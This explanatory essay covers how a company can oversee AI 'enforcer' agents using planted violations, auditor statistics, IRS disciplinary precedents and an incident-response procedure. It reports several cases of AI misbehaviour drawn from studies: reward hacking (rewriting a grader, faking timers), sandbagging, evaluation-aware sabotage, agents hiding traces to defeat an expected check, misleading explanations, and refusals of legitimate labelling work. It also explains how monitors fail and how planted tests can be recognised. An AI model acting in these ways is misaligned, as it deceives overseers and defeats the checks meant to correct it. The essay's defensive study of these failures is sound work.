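The result depends on Robinson having no way to learn what the owner told Friday except by checking. If Friday tells him, both can avoid effort and still get paid. Rahman points out that keeping quiet remains a stable outcome, but the contract doesn't stop Friday from telling Robinson. At the company, a working agent that carries out a planted breach must not be able to mention it in notes that the enforcer reads.

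Someone other than the worker or the monitor has to plant the breaches. If the monitor were also the owner, he would have to pay the worker himself, so he would have no reason to verify the work. Whoever plants the breaches also has to keep proof of which ones were planted, and the monitor has to trust that correct reports will earn the reward. Internal audit fits this role better than the enforcement team or the managers of the working agents.

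Planting slack days less often requires larger rewards. If the owner reduces them from 5% to 1% of days, the payment for correctly reporting one rises from $20 to $100. Rahman's general result allows payments of any size and assumes that people care only about their average gain. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows how much such assumptions matter. In its model, guardians have no ethical motives, each watches the next, and neighbours can bargain to avoid punishment. Monitoring is then impossible if rewards and punishments are limited. This conclusion is much more pessimistic than Hurwicz's, mainly because the model leaves out the honest people on whom Hurwicz partly relied.

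Finally, every breach that matters must leave a trace that some check could detect. If an enforcer's unjustified look at a file produces the same log entry as a justified one, planted violations can't be used to reward anyone for telling the two apart.

An AI enforcer earns no wage, and the nearest equivalent is its training. Gans and Holden (2026) argue in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that an AI provider can set much larger penalties than an employer can, because it writes the agent's objective. In their model, rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which cases the auditors will pick. If the agent can erase the evidence, the provider has to make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from a breach, for instance by giving it credit for stopping.

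In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but a published description of the test led them to expect a check on how they had obtained them. They kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat that check, which OpenAI's grader did not actually perform. Expecting a check did change the agents' behaviour, but mostly by leading them to try to hide what they had done.

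A company that rents its enforcers' model can't change the training objective, but it can still use planted violations to measure its enforcers' performance, choose between versions and decide when to withdraw one. These uses work even if the prospect of a reward doesn't affect the enforcer's behavior.

### Planted violations in practice

Airport screening is Rahman's main example of the method in use. A screener's job is to stay attentive, and only the screener knows whether they did. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport security, therefore tests its staff covertly by superimposing images of bombs on X-ray screens and having testers try to smuggle weapons through. US government investigators have also smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test patrols. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images of known quality to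 check whether workers are attentive.

These cases show how widely organisations use the method, but not how well it works. The Claude Code trial, in which people stopped only 13.6% of the planted commands, gives better evidence of its effectiveness. Without those commands, users' high approval rate could have meant either that the agent behaved well or that they weren't reading what they approved.

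Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used planted behaviour for training as well as testing. They hid instructions for an unwanted behaviour in a model's system prompt, the text that sets up how a model should act, and trained a small auditor model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find the behaviour. In early attempts, they rewarded the auditor for alarming findings, or for naming the behaviour when every model it audited had one. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming evidence or state conclusions it had not established.

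In the version that worked best, a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and half the training cases contained nothing to find. Haiku's audit quality rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and Haiku's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Rosu and Wang conclude that the clean cases were necessary to keep false alarms low. Rahman's contract similarly pays Bob for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong. The company should also include harmless actions in its tests, especially ones that look suspicious.

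### How many planted violations are enough

If an enforcer misses a share m of breaches, the chance that it catches all of n independent plants is:

(1 − m)^n

With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching all 59 plants is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. An enforcer that catches 59 out of 59 therefore supports the claim that its miss rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence, because a worse enforcer would pass less than one time in 20. Supporting a miss rate below 1% takes 299 plants without a miss. If the enforcer misses one or two, the company needs a larger test:

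| Plants missed | Plants needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Plants needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to choose a row before the test begins. If it keeps adding planted violations until the results look good, a poor enforcer will pass too often. Good enforcers will also often fail the smallest test. One that misses only 2% of breaches has about a 30% chance of catching all 59, so failing doesn't prove that an enforcer is worse than the 5% standard.

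Results from 59 planted violations support a claim only about the kind of violation they represent. If internal audit spreads them over the company's five rules, each rule gets about 12, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a miss rate as high as 22%. Testing each rule with 59 takes 295 planted violations. The company can pool results from several enforcers if they run on the same model with the same instructions and settings, but it can't pool the mail enforcer's results with the payment enforcer's. Fifty-nine near-copies of one email don't count as 59 tests, because an enforcer that misses one copy will probably miss them all.

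### Keeping the plants realistic and unrecognised

A test made of easy cases will make the miss rate look too low. If the planted emails have "customer list" in the subject line but real leaks are on page 40 of an attachment, 59 catches are evidence only about the obvious emails. Internal audit should base its test cases on breaches that the company or similar organisations have already had, including ones that someone discovered by accident. If it uses only breaches the enforcer caught, it will leave out the kinds the enforcer tends to miss.

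A worse problem is that an enforcer that can recognise planted violations can report all of them and still ignore real ones. METR researchers told a model to sabotage evaluations but not training tasks. In one transcript, the model reasoned that a person could finish the task within a few hours, concluded that it was probably a training task, and decided to do the work properly. An enforcer could use similar clues to decide when to be careful.

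Realistic tests are hard to make. Anthropic had an AI judge compare transcripts from automated audits with real Claude Code transcripts and pick the more realistic one. The judge picked the audit 4.6% of the time, where about 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The figure rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent had real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

The company can run the same comparison on its own planted violations, using a model that has no part in enforcement. If that model picks out the planted email from a pair much more than half the time, the enforcer probably can too. Planted violations should come from ordinary accounts at ordinary times, use the company's real tools, and be rare enough that they don't change what a normal week looks like.

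Realistic tests can also cause harm. If the enforcer clears a planted payment, a separate program has to stop it. Internal audit needs a sealed list of the planted violations so that nobody disciplines a working agent's manager over one, and so that later counts of real breaches exclude them.

### Planting breaches by a skilled insider

Testing whether the company catches an enforcer's own breaches takes more effort, because an enforcer knows more than a working agent about how to make a breach look normal. A test copy of the enforcer that opens the wrong mailbox is a fair test of whether the company would catch a careless breach, but testing for deliberate ones requires someone skilled to design a breach and hide it.

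*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding test of this kind. One expert researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then made 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion, for example by choosing a poor training method or leaving out results. Twenty-five auditors examined one version at a time for 90 minutes. They had the code, the activity logs, AI assistance and as much computing as they wanted, and they knew that half of the versions were sabotaged on average.

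The human auditors did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 where guessing would give 0.5. At one threshold they flagged 51% of the sabotaged versions but also 31% of the honest ones. They fully identified the method of sabotage in 17% of the cases they encountered, and for 16 of the 33 methods, no auditor identified the method even partly. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified the method in 32% of cases, although it could not run experiments. The difference between it and the human auditors could still be due to chance.

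Auditors who found one flaw could still miss others. In one sabotaged version, four of the five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none identified the other two. Combining audits helped because auditors noticed different things. On a scale that gives half credit for partial answers, a single human audit scored 21.9% on average, two combined scored 33.9%, and all the audits of a version combined scored 47%. The combined scores assume that someone can tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

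One person, who already knew the honest results, did all the sabotage, and a research project has more places to hide a flaw than a ticket check. The study is most relevant to enforcer decisions that require judgement, such as how much of a customer's file to read. For these decisions, a reviewer who finds one breach should keep looking for others, and the company should assign two reviewers to serious cases. Since AI reviewers can be lenient towards their own actions, some of the planted breaches should come from the reviewer's own model.

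### AI auditors on METR's transcripts

More data are available on how well AI auditors detect misconduct in ordinary agent logs. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, of which 1,014 were harmless. The dataset concentrates on two kinds of misbehaviour:

- Reward hacking means exploiting a task or its scoring in a way its designers did not intend. For instance, an agent told to make a training program faster skipped the training and submitted the original model.
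- Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example by making mistakes on purpose or giving up early.

An enforcer would be reward hacking if it closed cases unread to meet a quota, and sandbagging if it checked badly while appearing to try.

The 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking arose in METR's normal testing, but most of the sandbagging cases were planted. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, then had another model edit the transcripts to remove mentions of the instruction from the agent's reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, and says it found no severe unprompted sandbagging.

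METR gave each AI auditor a transcript and asked for a score from 0 to 10. It set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, roughly what its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best auditors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect, probably because some sandbagging leaves no sign in the agent's actions.

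Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with two of METR's original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 98% for reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging. Newer models therefore seem to catch little more sandbagging than the 78% caught in METR's test.

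Every auditor caught OpenAI's o3 model when it rewrote the function that graded its work so that every submission passed. The model had described the trick in its reasoning, which made it easier to catch. Auditors missed subtler cases, and METR's earlier tests show that they can miss blatant ones too. In one test, an agent asked to speed up a program changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The auditor, o4-mini, gave this a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

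Refusals are a separate failure. Fable 5 and Opus 5 would not label the transcripts for Hall and Thompson, who suspect that a different prompt might have worked but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. *How good are slop vestigators*, a September 2026 test of AI investigators, had similar problems. Fable 5.1 refused every request. Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, but in five of its six runs the system switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through. Shenoy and colleagues were able to use Fable 5.1 in their study, so refusals seem to depend on the task and its wording. The company should test for refusals before it relies on a reviewer, and log which model produced each verdict.

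### Why most flags are wrong

Detecting 80% of breaches with 5% false alarms sounds adequate, but the result depends on how rare breaches are. If 200 of the 200,000 enforcer actions in a month are breaches, the other 199,800 are harmless:

- Correct flags: 0.80 × 200 = 160
- False flags: 0.05 × 199,800 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are right: 160 ÷ 10,150 ≈ 1.6%

A person would have to read about 63 flags to find one breach. Reading the month's flags at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, the work of some 11 full-time staff. The enforcer would still have left 40 breaches unflagged.

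A better detection rate would hardly help. If the auditor caught all 200 breaches and raised the same number of false alarms, just under 2% of its flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right at 80% detection, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.08%. Shenoy and colleagues similarly calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of human auditors' flags would be right.

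The figure of 200 breaches is invented, and real rates may be much higher for some kinds of misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in about 2%. If 2% of the company's enforcer actions were breaches, the same auditor would raise 3,200 correct flags and 9,800 false ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

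### A second stage

One remedy is to have a second reviewer examine only what the first one flagged. In Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a sceptical verifier of the sessions that the first check had marked as severe.

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code shows roughly how much a second look can help. At its rates of 0.4% false alarms and 17% missed breaches, the company would get 166 correct flags and about 800 false ones, so about 17% of flags would be right. People could read all of them in about 160 hours, roughly one full-time job. However, two looks miss more breaches than one, and the second look helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes.

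Requiring several weak signs before raising a flag can also reduce false alarms, but it needs testing on the company's own cases. The system in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) flags an agent after one action that looks malicious or three that look suspicious. The three-action rule added eight correct detections and one false alarm on one set of transcripts, but two correct detections and five false alarms on another.

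The same study reports that, in each of two simulated companies of agents, the system caught all ten attacks and raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs. Ten harmless runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the formula used for planted violations, the true rate could be as high as 26%, and the company needs one far below 1%.

### Stricter review of high-risk actions

The company could also limit the full check to actions that can do the most damage. Suppose each enforcer takes 300 actions a month that release payments or change permissions, or 6,000 for all 20, and that half of the 200 breaches are among them. A check with 80% detection and 5% false alarms would then flag 80 breaches and 295 harmless actions:

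| Check | Breaches flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at all 200,000 actions | 160 | 9,990 | 1.6% |
| Two looks at all actions, at Anthropic's rates | 166 | about 800 | 17% |
| One look at 6,000 high-risk actions | 80 | 295 | 21% |

People could read these 375 flags in about 63 hours. The company could use a more sensitive threshold here, because doubling the false-alarm rate to 10% would add only 295 flags.

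The improvement depends entirely on breaches being more common among the high-risk actions. If breaches were spread evenly, only six of the 200 would be in this group, and the share of correct flags would fall back to 1.6%. Checking only the high-risk actions also leaves 100 breaches unchecked among the other 194,000, and gives an enforcer a reason to do its damage there, for example by opening many files without changing any permissions. The company still needs to estimate how many breaches happen outside the group.

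### Estimating how common breaches are

Hall and Thompson conclude that the AI auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Estimating requires far fewer human readings because people don't have to resolve every flag.

The simplest method corrects the share of actions flagged for the auditor's known errors:

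share of breaches = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.075% of actions, so the formula gives (5.075 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 0.1%, or 200 breaches. But when breaches are this rare, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 4.9% instead of 5%, the same flags would imply about 470 breaches. At a breach rate of 2%, the same error would change the estimate only from 2% to 2.1%.

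For rare breaches, people have to read some of the flags. Suppose they read a random 1,000 of the 10,150 and find 16 real breaches, which takes about 170 hours. That implies about 160 breaches among all the flags. If tests with planted violations show that the auditor detects 80% of breaches, the total is about 160 ÷ 0.80 = 200. Chance variation in the 16 findings alone gives a range of roughly 115 to 330. Reading a plain random sample of 2,000 actions would take twice as long and give a much less precise estimate, since finding two breaches would be compatible with a total from about 25 to 720.

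The estimate is accurate only if the auditor catches planted breaches at the same rate as real ones. If it catches 80% of the planted breaches but only 40% of the real ones, the 160 breaches among the flags would give an estimate of 200 when the true total is 400. People can partially check the estimate by reading a sample of unflagged actions, as in the company's below-threshold tests, but with 240 missed breaches among nearly 190,000 unflagged actions, they would find only about one in every 800 they read.

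## Responding when the enforcer breaks a rule

When a check catches an enforcer breaking a rule, someone has to decide how to respond. The closest human precedent is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which uses a computer program to check whether its own employees obey the tax laws they enforce. The program has missed some cases, but the larger failures were in how managers responded to the cases it found.

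### How the IRS checks its own staff

The IRS's Employee Tax Compliance programme dates from 1995, according to Nextgov's *Tax compliance software fails IRS* (2011). Twice a year, the IRS matches its staff records against tax accounts to find employees who seem to have filed late or not at all, paid late, or understated their tax. Programme staff research each match and write to the employee if the records don't explain it. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, they refer the case to the employee's managers, and labour relations specialists advise on it.

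Most matches turn out to be harmless or minor. *Review of the Internal Revenue Service’s Process to Address Violations* (2015), by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, counted 128,855 possible cases in the ten fiscal years to 2013. Programme staff referred only about 13,000 of them to managers.

Section 1203 of a 1998 reform act requires the IRS to dismiss employees for any of ten kinds of misconduct. Two of these are wilfully failing to file their own tax return on time and wilfully understating the tax they owe. A violation is wilful if the employee knew the duty and intentionally broke it without reasonable cause. Late payment is not on the list but can still lead to discipline. The other eight kinds include threatening someone with an audit for personal gain and destroying documents to hide a mistake. Only the IRS Commissioner can reduce the penalty, and nobody can appeal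 that decision.

IRS employees therefore follow the same tax law as everyone else but can also lose their jobs for breaking it.

### Cases that the matching missed

The inspector general searched for cases that the matching had missed, and TIGTA's *IRS Needs to Improve Oversight Of Its Employees' Compliance With Tax Laws* (2011) reports 133 such employees over two years who might have broken the tax laws. According to Fox News, an IRS spokeswoman said that nearly half of them had filed late but were owed refunds.

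The IRS reports that about 3% of its employees are non-compliant each year. For a staff of 85,000, roughly its size in 2023, that would be about 2,550 people a year, so 133 in two years is a small addition. But the auditors may have missed cases too, especially if an employee had income that didn't appear in any tax record.

The IRS had also sharply reduced the programme's focus, partly because a study had found its employees more compliant than the public. TIGTA accepted the aim of using resources efficiently but wanted the IRS to review the programme's direction periodically. The IRS agreed to investigate the 133 cases and review its software. It refused to develop new checks specifically for its staff, saying the checks it used for all taxpayers were sufficient. The employees' union also opposed spending more on what it called a "minuscule number", according to Government Executive's *IRS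 has difficulty ensuring its own employees’ tax compliance* (2011).

The company could make the same argument if its enforcers broke fewer rules than its working agents. A low breach rate is a fair reason to check less often, but the company has to keep measuring the rate. It should also consider how much damage each breach can do, since one bad enforcer can let through many breaches by other agents.

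### What managers did with the cases

The inspector general found more serious problems in the decisions that followed. In fiscal 2017, managers closed 1,250 cases of late filing or understated tax and judged 90 of them wilful. TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Ensure That Employee Tax Compliance Cases Are Adjudicated* (2019) examined a random sample of 50 cases. In 21 of them, managers had not properly decided whether the violation was wilful. In 19 of those, they had considered only whether the employee had an excuse, such as forgetfulness or trouble with tax software. TIGTA estimated that managers had failed to decide wilfulness properly in about 530 of the 1,250 cases, or 42%, with a 90% confidence interval of 391 to 668 cases.

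Nearly two thirds of the cases involved people in tax-related jobs, who should have known the rules. Fifteen employees already had a wilful violation on record, and managers decided that eight of them had not acted wilfully this time. The auditors also picked 22 cases with warning signs, such as earlier discipline, and concluded that the facts did not support the manager's decision in 13 of them. All 13 decisions favoured the employee by finding no wilful violation. The 22 cases are not a fair sample of the rest.

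Even a finding of wilful misconduct usually did not end in dismissal:

| Period | Wilful tax cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2004 to 2013 | 1,580 | 400 dismissed, 220 resigned or retired, 960 received a lesser penalty |
| October 2021 to April 2023 | 70 | 20 dismissed, 47 suspended, 3 not disclosed |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 106 | 21 dismissed, 85 still in process |

The second row comes from TIGTA's *Ninety-Five Percent of IRS and Contractor Employees Were Tax Compliant* (2024) and the third from its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The latest figures leave out any outcome with three or fewer employees, so the true total may be slightly higher.

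The law allows lesser penalties, so these figures alone don't prove that the IRS was too lenient. But in 2015, auditors found that employees had received different penalties for similar violations, and they found no explanation in the files for why the Commissioner had spared some of them. In 2024, the IRS still had no specific written description of the factors its review board weighs before advising the Commissioner. It agreed to put the board's policies and procedures into one document.

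Other parts of the agency often ignored the outcome as well. Of 364 employees with wilful cases closed in fiscal 2009 to 2013, 108 received an award, promotion or similar benefit within a year, some only three days after being disciplined. The company could make the same mistake if one department restricted an enforcer and another then gave it new powers. Its access system should check for open incidents before granting any new access.

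The inspector general also depends on the IRS for its disciplinary figures. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) has empty tables for April to September 2025 because the IRS could not supply the data during a government shutdown. The company's internal auditors can avoid this problem by counting incidents from their own copy of the log.

Despite these failures, holding employees to account may have helped. Tax confidentiality law stops the IRS from telling most federal agencies which of their employees owe tax, but the Treasury, which includes the IRS, can discipline its own employees. According to TIGTA's *Federal Employee and Retiree Trends Show Increased Tax Noncompliance* (2026), 2.4% of Treasury employees were behind on their taxes in fiscal 2024, compared with 6.9% of all federal civilian employees. TIGTA attributes the low Treasury rate to this accountability. Treasury employees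 probably also know more about tax than most, so the threat of discipline may explain only part of the gap.

### Pay that a corrupt enforcer would lose

Dismissal deters people who value their jobs. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes using this to prevent corruption by monitoring enforcers and paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that a corrupt enforcer risks losing a valuable job.

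In a simple version, an official keeps a bribe even if caught but then loses the job. Honesty pays if:

extra value of the job ≥ bribe ÷ chance of dismissal

If the bribe is $5,000 and the chance of dismissal is 10%, the job has to be worth at least $50,000 more than the official's next best option. To recover the cost of the higher pay, Becker and Stigler suggest charging new officials an entrance fee. The fee works like a deposit that honest officials earn back through their salaries.

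Lenient decisions after detection can undo much of the benefit of good detection, because they lower the chance of dismissal. Only about a quarter of the wilful cases at the IRS in fiscal 2004 to 2013 ended in dismissal. If the official in the example had a 10% chance of getting caught but only a quarter of those caught lost their jobs, the chance of dismissal would be 2.5% and the job would have to be worth $200,000 more.

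Several of the proposal's premises fail for software. An AI enforcer has no salary to lose and no other job to compare with this one. It may not remember the breach when it is punished, so the copy that the company switches off may share only a model with the copy that broke the rule. There is also no good reason to assume that an enforcer considers its own future when it decides whether to open a file. A provider can build penalties into training, as Gans and Holden propose, but that changes how later versions behave and does not make a deployed enforcer fear dismissal.

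Becker and Stigler also consider giving enforcers a share of the compensation that victims receive. An AI enforcer can't spend money, so this would not motivate it either.

The original proposal still works for the people and firms behind the enforcer. The company could withhold part of the supplier's fee for a year and pay it only if tests and incident reviews find no serious fault in the model. The amount withheld should depend on how much the supplier could save by doing poor work and how likely the company is to notice.

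### When stating a penalty makes compliance worse

Telling an AI agent about a penalty can make it less likely to obey. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested 12 models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat system. An employee asked for toner, and the assistant chose among five suppliers. Environmental rules required a certified supplier for any purchase over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took seven days to deliver, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and took two.

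The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the penalty, and ran each combination 25 times. In the small-penalty version, the instructions described a $2,400 fine and a random audit that was unlikely to flag the company. The fine equalled the saving from using the cheapest supplier, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless an audit was certain.

When the rule was worded as a command with no fine mentioned, ten of the 12 models obeyed every time. Adding the small fine lowered compliance in seven models and left the other five at 100%:

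| Model | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |

The paper's introduction overstates these results by saying that penalty information reduced compliance in all the models. With at most 25 usable answers per combination, only the drops for Gemini and Gemma are clearly larger than chance would produce. The effect was more widespread when the instructions merely stated that a regulation existed. Kimi's compliance then fell from 93% to 40%, and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 60% to 8%.

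The researchers compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Parents seemed to start treating late pick-up as a service they could pay for rather than a failure of duty. Some of the models likewise appear to have compared the fine with the saving. Gemini returned to 100% when the instructions described a large fine and a likely audit.

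In this experiment, the simulated company would have paid the fine, so the study does not test whether an agent responds to a threat against itself. It also covers only one kind of purchase, and anyone can download ten of the 12 models. Still, the company running the enforcer should not put "a breach costs $2,400 and we check 1% of actions" into its instructions without testing the effect. It can publish the penalties that apply to suppliers and staff, and give the enforcer a plain command.

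Other changes had larger effects. Telling Grok that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. A deadline lowered compliance the most, to 9% or below for every model with the neutral wording and the small fine. Under the same pressure, adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%. Across nine kinds of pressure, that instruction raised Grok's compliance by an average of 76 percentage points but GLM's by only seven, so a remedy that works for one enforcer may fail for another.

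The main purpose of penalizing an AI enforcer is to prevent further harm and correct the fault. The company can take away the enforcer's powers, change its instructions or replace its model, and should judge each measure by whether the breaches stop.

### A response procedure

1. Preserve the records before anyone changes the enforcer.
2. Suspend the enforcer, or withdraw the powers it misused.
3. Hand its work to a substitute that has already passed the company's tests.
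4. Find the cause, including any rule, setting or instruction that contributed.
5. Re-examine the decisions the enforcer made while that cause was present.
6. Correct the harm to anyone it wrongly blocked, and to anyone hurt by what it wrongly cleared.
7. Retest the enforcer before it returns to work.

Suppose a mail enforcer has a standing ticket for the sales and customer service mailboxes. A reviewer checking a random 1% of its actions finds that the enforcer opened a message in the payroll mailbox, which no ticket covers.

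Internal audit copies the log, the enforcer's instructions and memory, its settings, the tickets and the exact model version. It also stops the scheduled deletion of the messages involved. The auditors can ask the enforcer why it opened the message, but they should treat its answer only as a lead to check.

At the same time, IT operations withdraws the enforcer's access to all mailboxes. Similarly, IRS procedures require the agency to remove contractors' access to its buildings and systems when it identifies tax non-compliance, whereas employees' cases go through a longer disciplinary process. A narrower restriction, such as blocking only the payroll mailbox, would be enough if the auditors already knew that the fault affected nothing else.

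A fixed program could suspend an enforcer automatically for a missing ticket, because it can test exactly whether the ticket exists. An AI check should not suspend an enforcer on its own. If an enforcer takes 10,000 harmless actions a month, even an AI check with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would wrongly suspend it about 40 times a month.

The company has to have a substitute enforcer ready before an incident. Another copy with the same model and instructions may have the same fault, so the substitute could be an earlier approved version or a different model. If neither has passed the tests, the company can hold outgoing mail while people check the urgent messages, which is a limited form of failing closed.

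To find the cause, the auditors compare the enforcer's current instructions with the last approved version. They find that on 2 March the enforcement team added a line telling the enforcer to clear its backlog by Friday each week. They then run copies of the enforcer on the same cases in a closed test system, 50 times with the line and 50 times without it. If the copies open the payroll mailbox in 30 runs with the line and one run without it, the deadline is very probably a large part of the cause. The mail server also contributed, because it let the enforcer open a mailbox without checking for a ticket.

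The auditors found one breach in a 1% sample, so there could be about 100 in total, and they have to check the rest. The enforcer took about 7,000 actions in the three weeks after the change. A program compares all of them with the tickets and finds 140 payroll messages that the enforcer should not have opened.

The deadline may also have made the enforcer careless in its ordinary work. Suppose it cleared 5,000 outgoing messages in those weeks. People recheck a random 300 and find six that it should have flagged, which implies about 100 wrong clearances in total, with a 95% range of roughly 40 to 215. That would justify having a second reviewer screen all 5,000 and people read what it flags. The company should start the review period when the cause began, rather than look back a set six months as U.S. Bank did. If the start date is unclear, it should go back to the last test that would have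 exposed the fault.

The company then releases any mail the enforcer wrongly blocked and removes the false breaches from the working agents' records. If the enforcer wrongly cleared mail, the company tries to recover the data and tells the affected customers. It also tells the payroll staff whose messages the enforcer read. It deletes what the enforcer saved from those messages once the auditors have a sealed copy. The data protection officer decides whether the law requires a report to a regulator.

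Before the enforcer returns, the team removes the deadline and IT operations makes the mail server refuse any request without a valid ticket. Internal audit then gives a test copy realistic chances to repeat the breach, with the new server check turned off and a large backlog waiting. The copy must complete 299 varied trials without a breach, which supports a breach rate below 1% in such situations. With up to 10,000 actions a month, even that rate could mean many breaches, so the server check is the more important fix. The copy must also pass the usual planted-violation test, in case the changes made it worse at detecting leaks. For the first month after the enforcer returns, reviewers could check 20% of its actions instead of 1%.

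### Who decides

At the IRS, an employee's managers decide whether a violation was wilful, and labour relations specialists can disagree but can't overrule them. In the company, the equivalent would be letting the enforcement team judge its own enforcer while the team's backlog grows. The team should supply the facts and make the repairs, but internal audit should determine the cause, and a named executive outside the team should decide when the enforcer returns. Anyone on duty in IT operations should be able to suspend the enforcer without waiting for internal audit or the executive.

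TIGTA recommended that IRS managers comment on wilfulness first and reasonable cause separately, so that a good excuse could not replace a finding about what happened. The company's incident form should likewise establish whether the enforcer broke the rule before asking why. It should then record how likely the breach is to recur and who it harmed. The company doesn't have to decide whether the enforcer intended anything, but evidence that it hid the breach matters because it affects how far anyone can trust the rest of its log. A clean-sounding explanation is weak evidence that no breach occurred. In the purchasing experiment, 4% of 6,743 violations came with an explanation that never mentioned the rule, and two of the most compliant models had the highest rates of such explanations.

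If the executive decides on a milder response than the procedure prescribes, the form should give the reason and compare it with earlier cases.

### Equal treatment with working agents

If a working agent would lose access to personal data for opening a mailbox without a ticket, so should an enforcer that does the same. The company will be tempted to make exceptions, because suspending an enforcer delays every agent it checks. A tested substitute would reduce that delay, leaving the company much less reason to make an exception.

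Enforcers should arguably be treated more strictly, as section 1203 does with IRS employees, because an enforcer usually has wider access and a fault in it casts doubt on its decisions about others. But a severe automatic penalty can make people reluctant to rule that a breach occurred. That might explain why IRS managers so often skipped the question of wilfulness, although the audits did not test this. The company can avoid this problem by applying the same quick, easily reversed first response to every agent. Enforcers should then face a longer review of past decisions and a harder retest, because more depends on their work.

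The rules also have to cover all enforcers equally. In 2023, six IRS contractors with unfiled tax returns worked through other government agencies, and the IRS said it had no authority to check their taxes. If the company rents an enforcer from an outside firm, the contract should give the company the right to suspend the enforcer and inspect its records.

### The people behind the enforcer

Since an enforcer can't compensate anyone or learn from a reprimand the way a person might, responsibility has to rest with the people and organisations that control it. In the example, the enforcement team added the deadline, IT operations left the mailbox open, and the supplier provided a model that put speed ahead of a rule. Each should answer for the part it could have prevented. The company still owes a remedy to the people whose messages the enforcer read, and should not make them wait while it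 argues with the supplier.

Whoever chooses the model bears much of the responsibility when it breaks a rule. In the purchasing experiment, overall compliance under the same instructions ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted the result. A manager who picked an enforcer only on price and general test scores could have tested whether it follows the company's own rules.

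Before an enforcer starts work, the company should name a person responsible for it and give that person the power to stop it. It isn't fair to blame someone for the outcome if they couldn't change the instructions or refuse a deadline. The company should also treat an honest mistake that is reported quickly much more leniently than an attempt to hide one. The manager who added the deadline may be the only person who remembers doing so, and the auditors will find the cause sooner if that manager has no reason to keep quiet.
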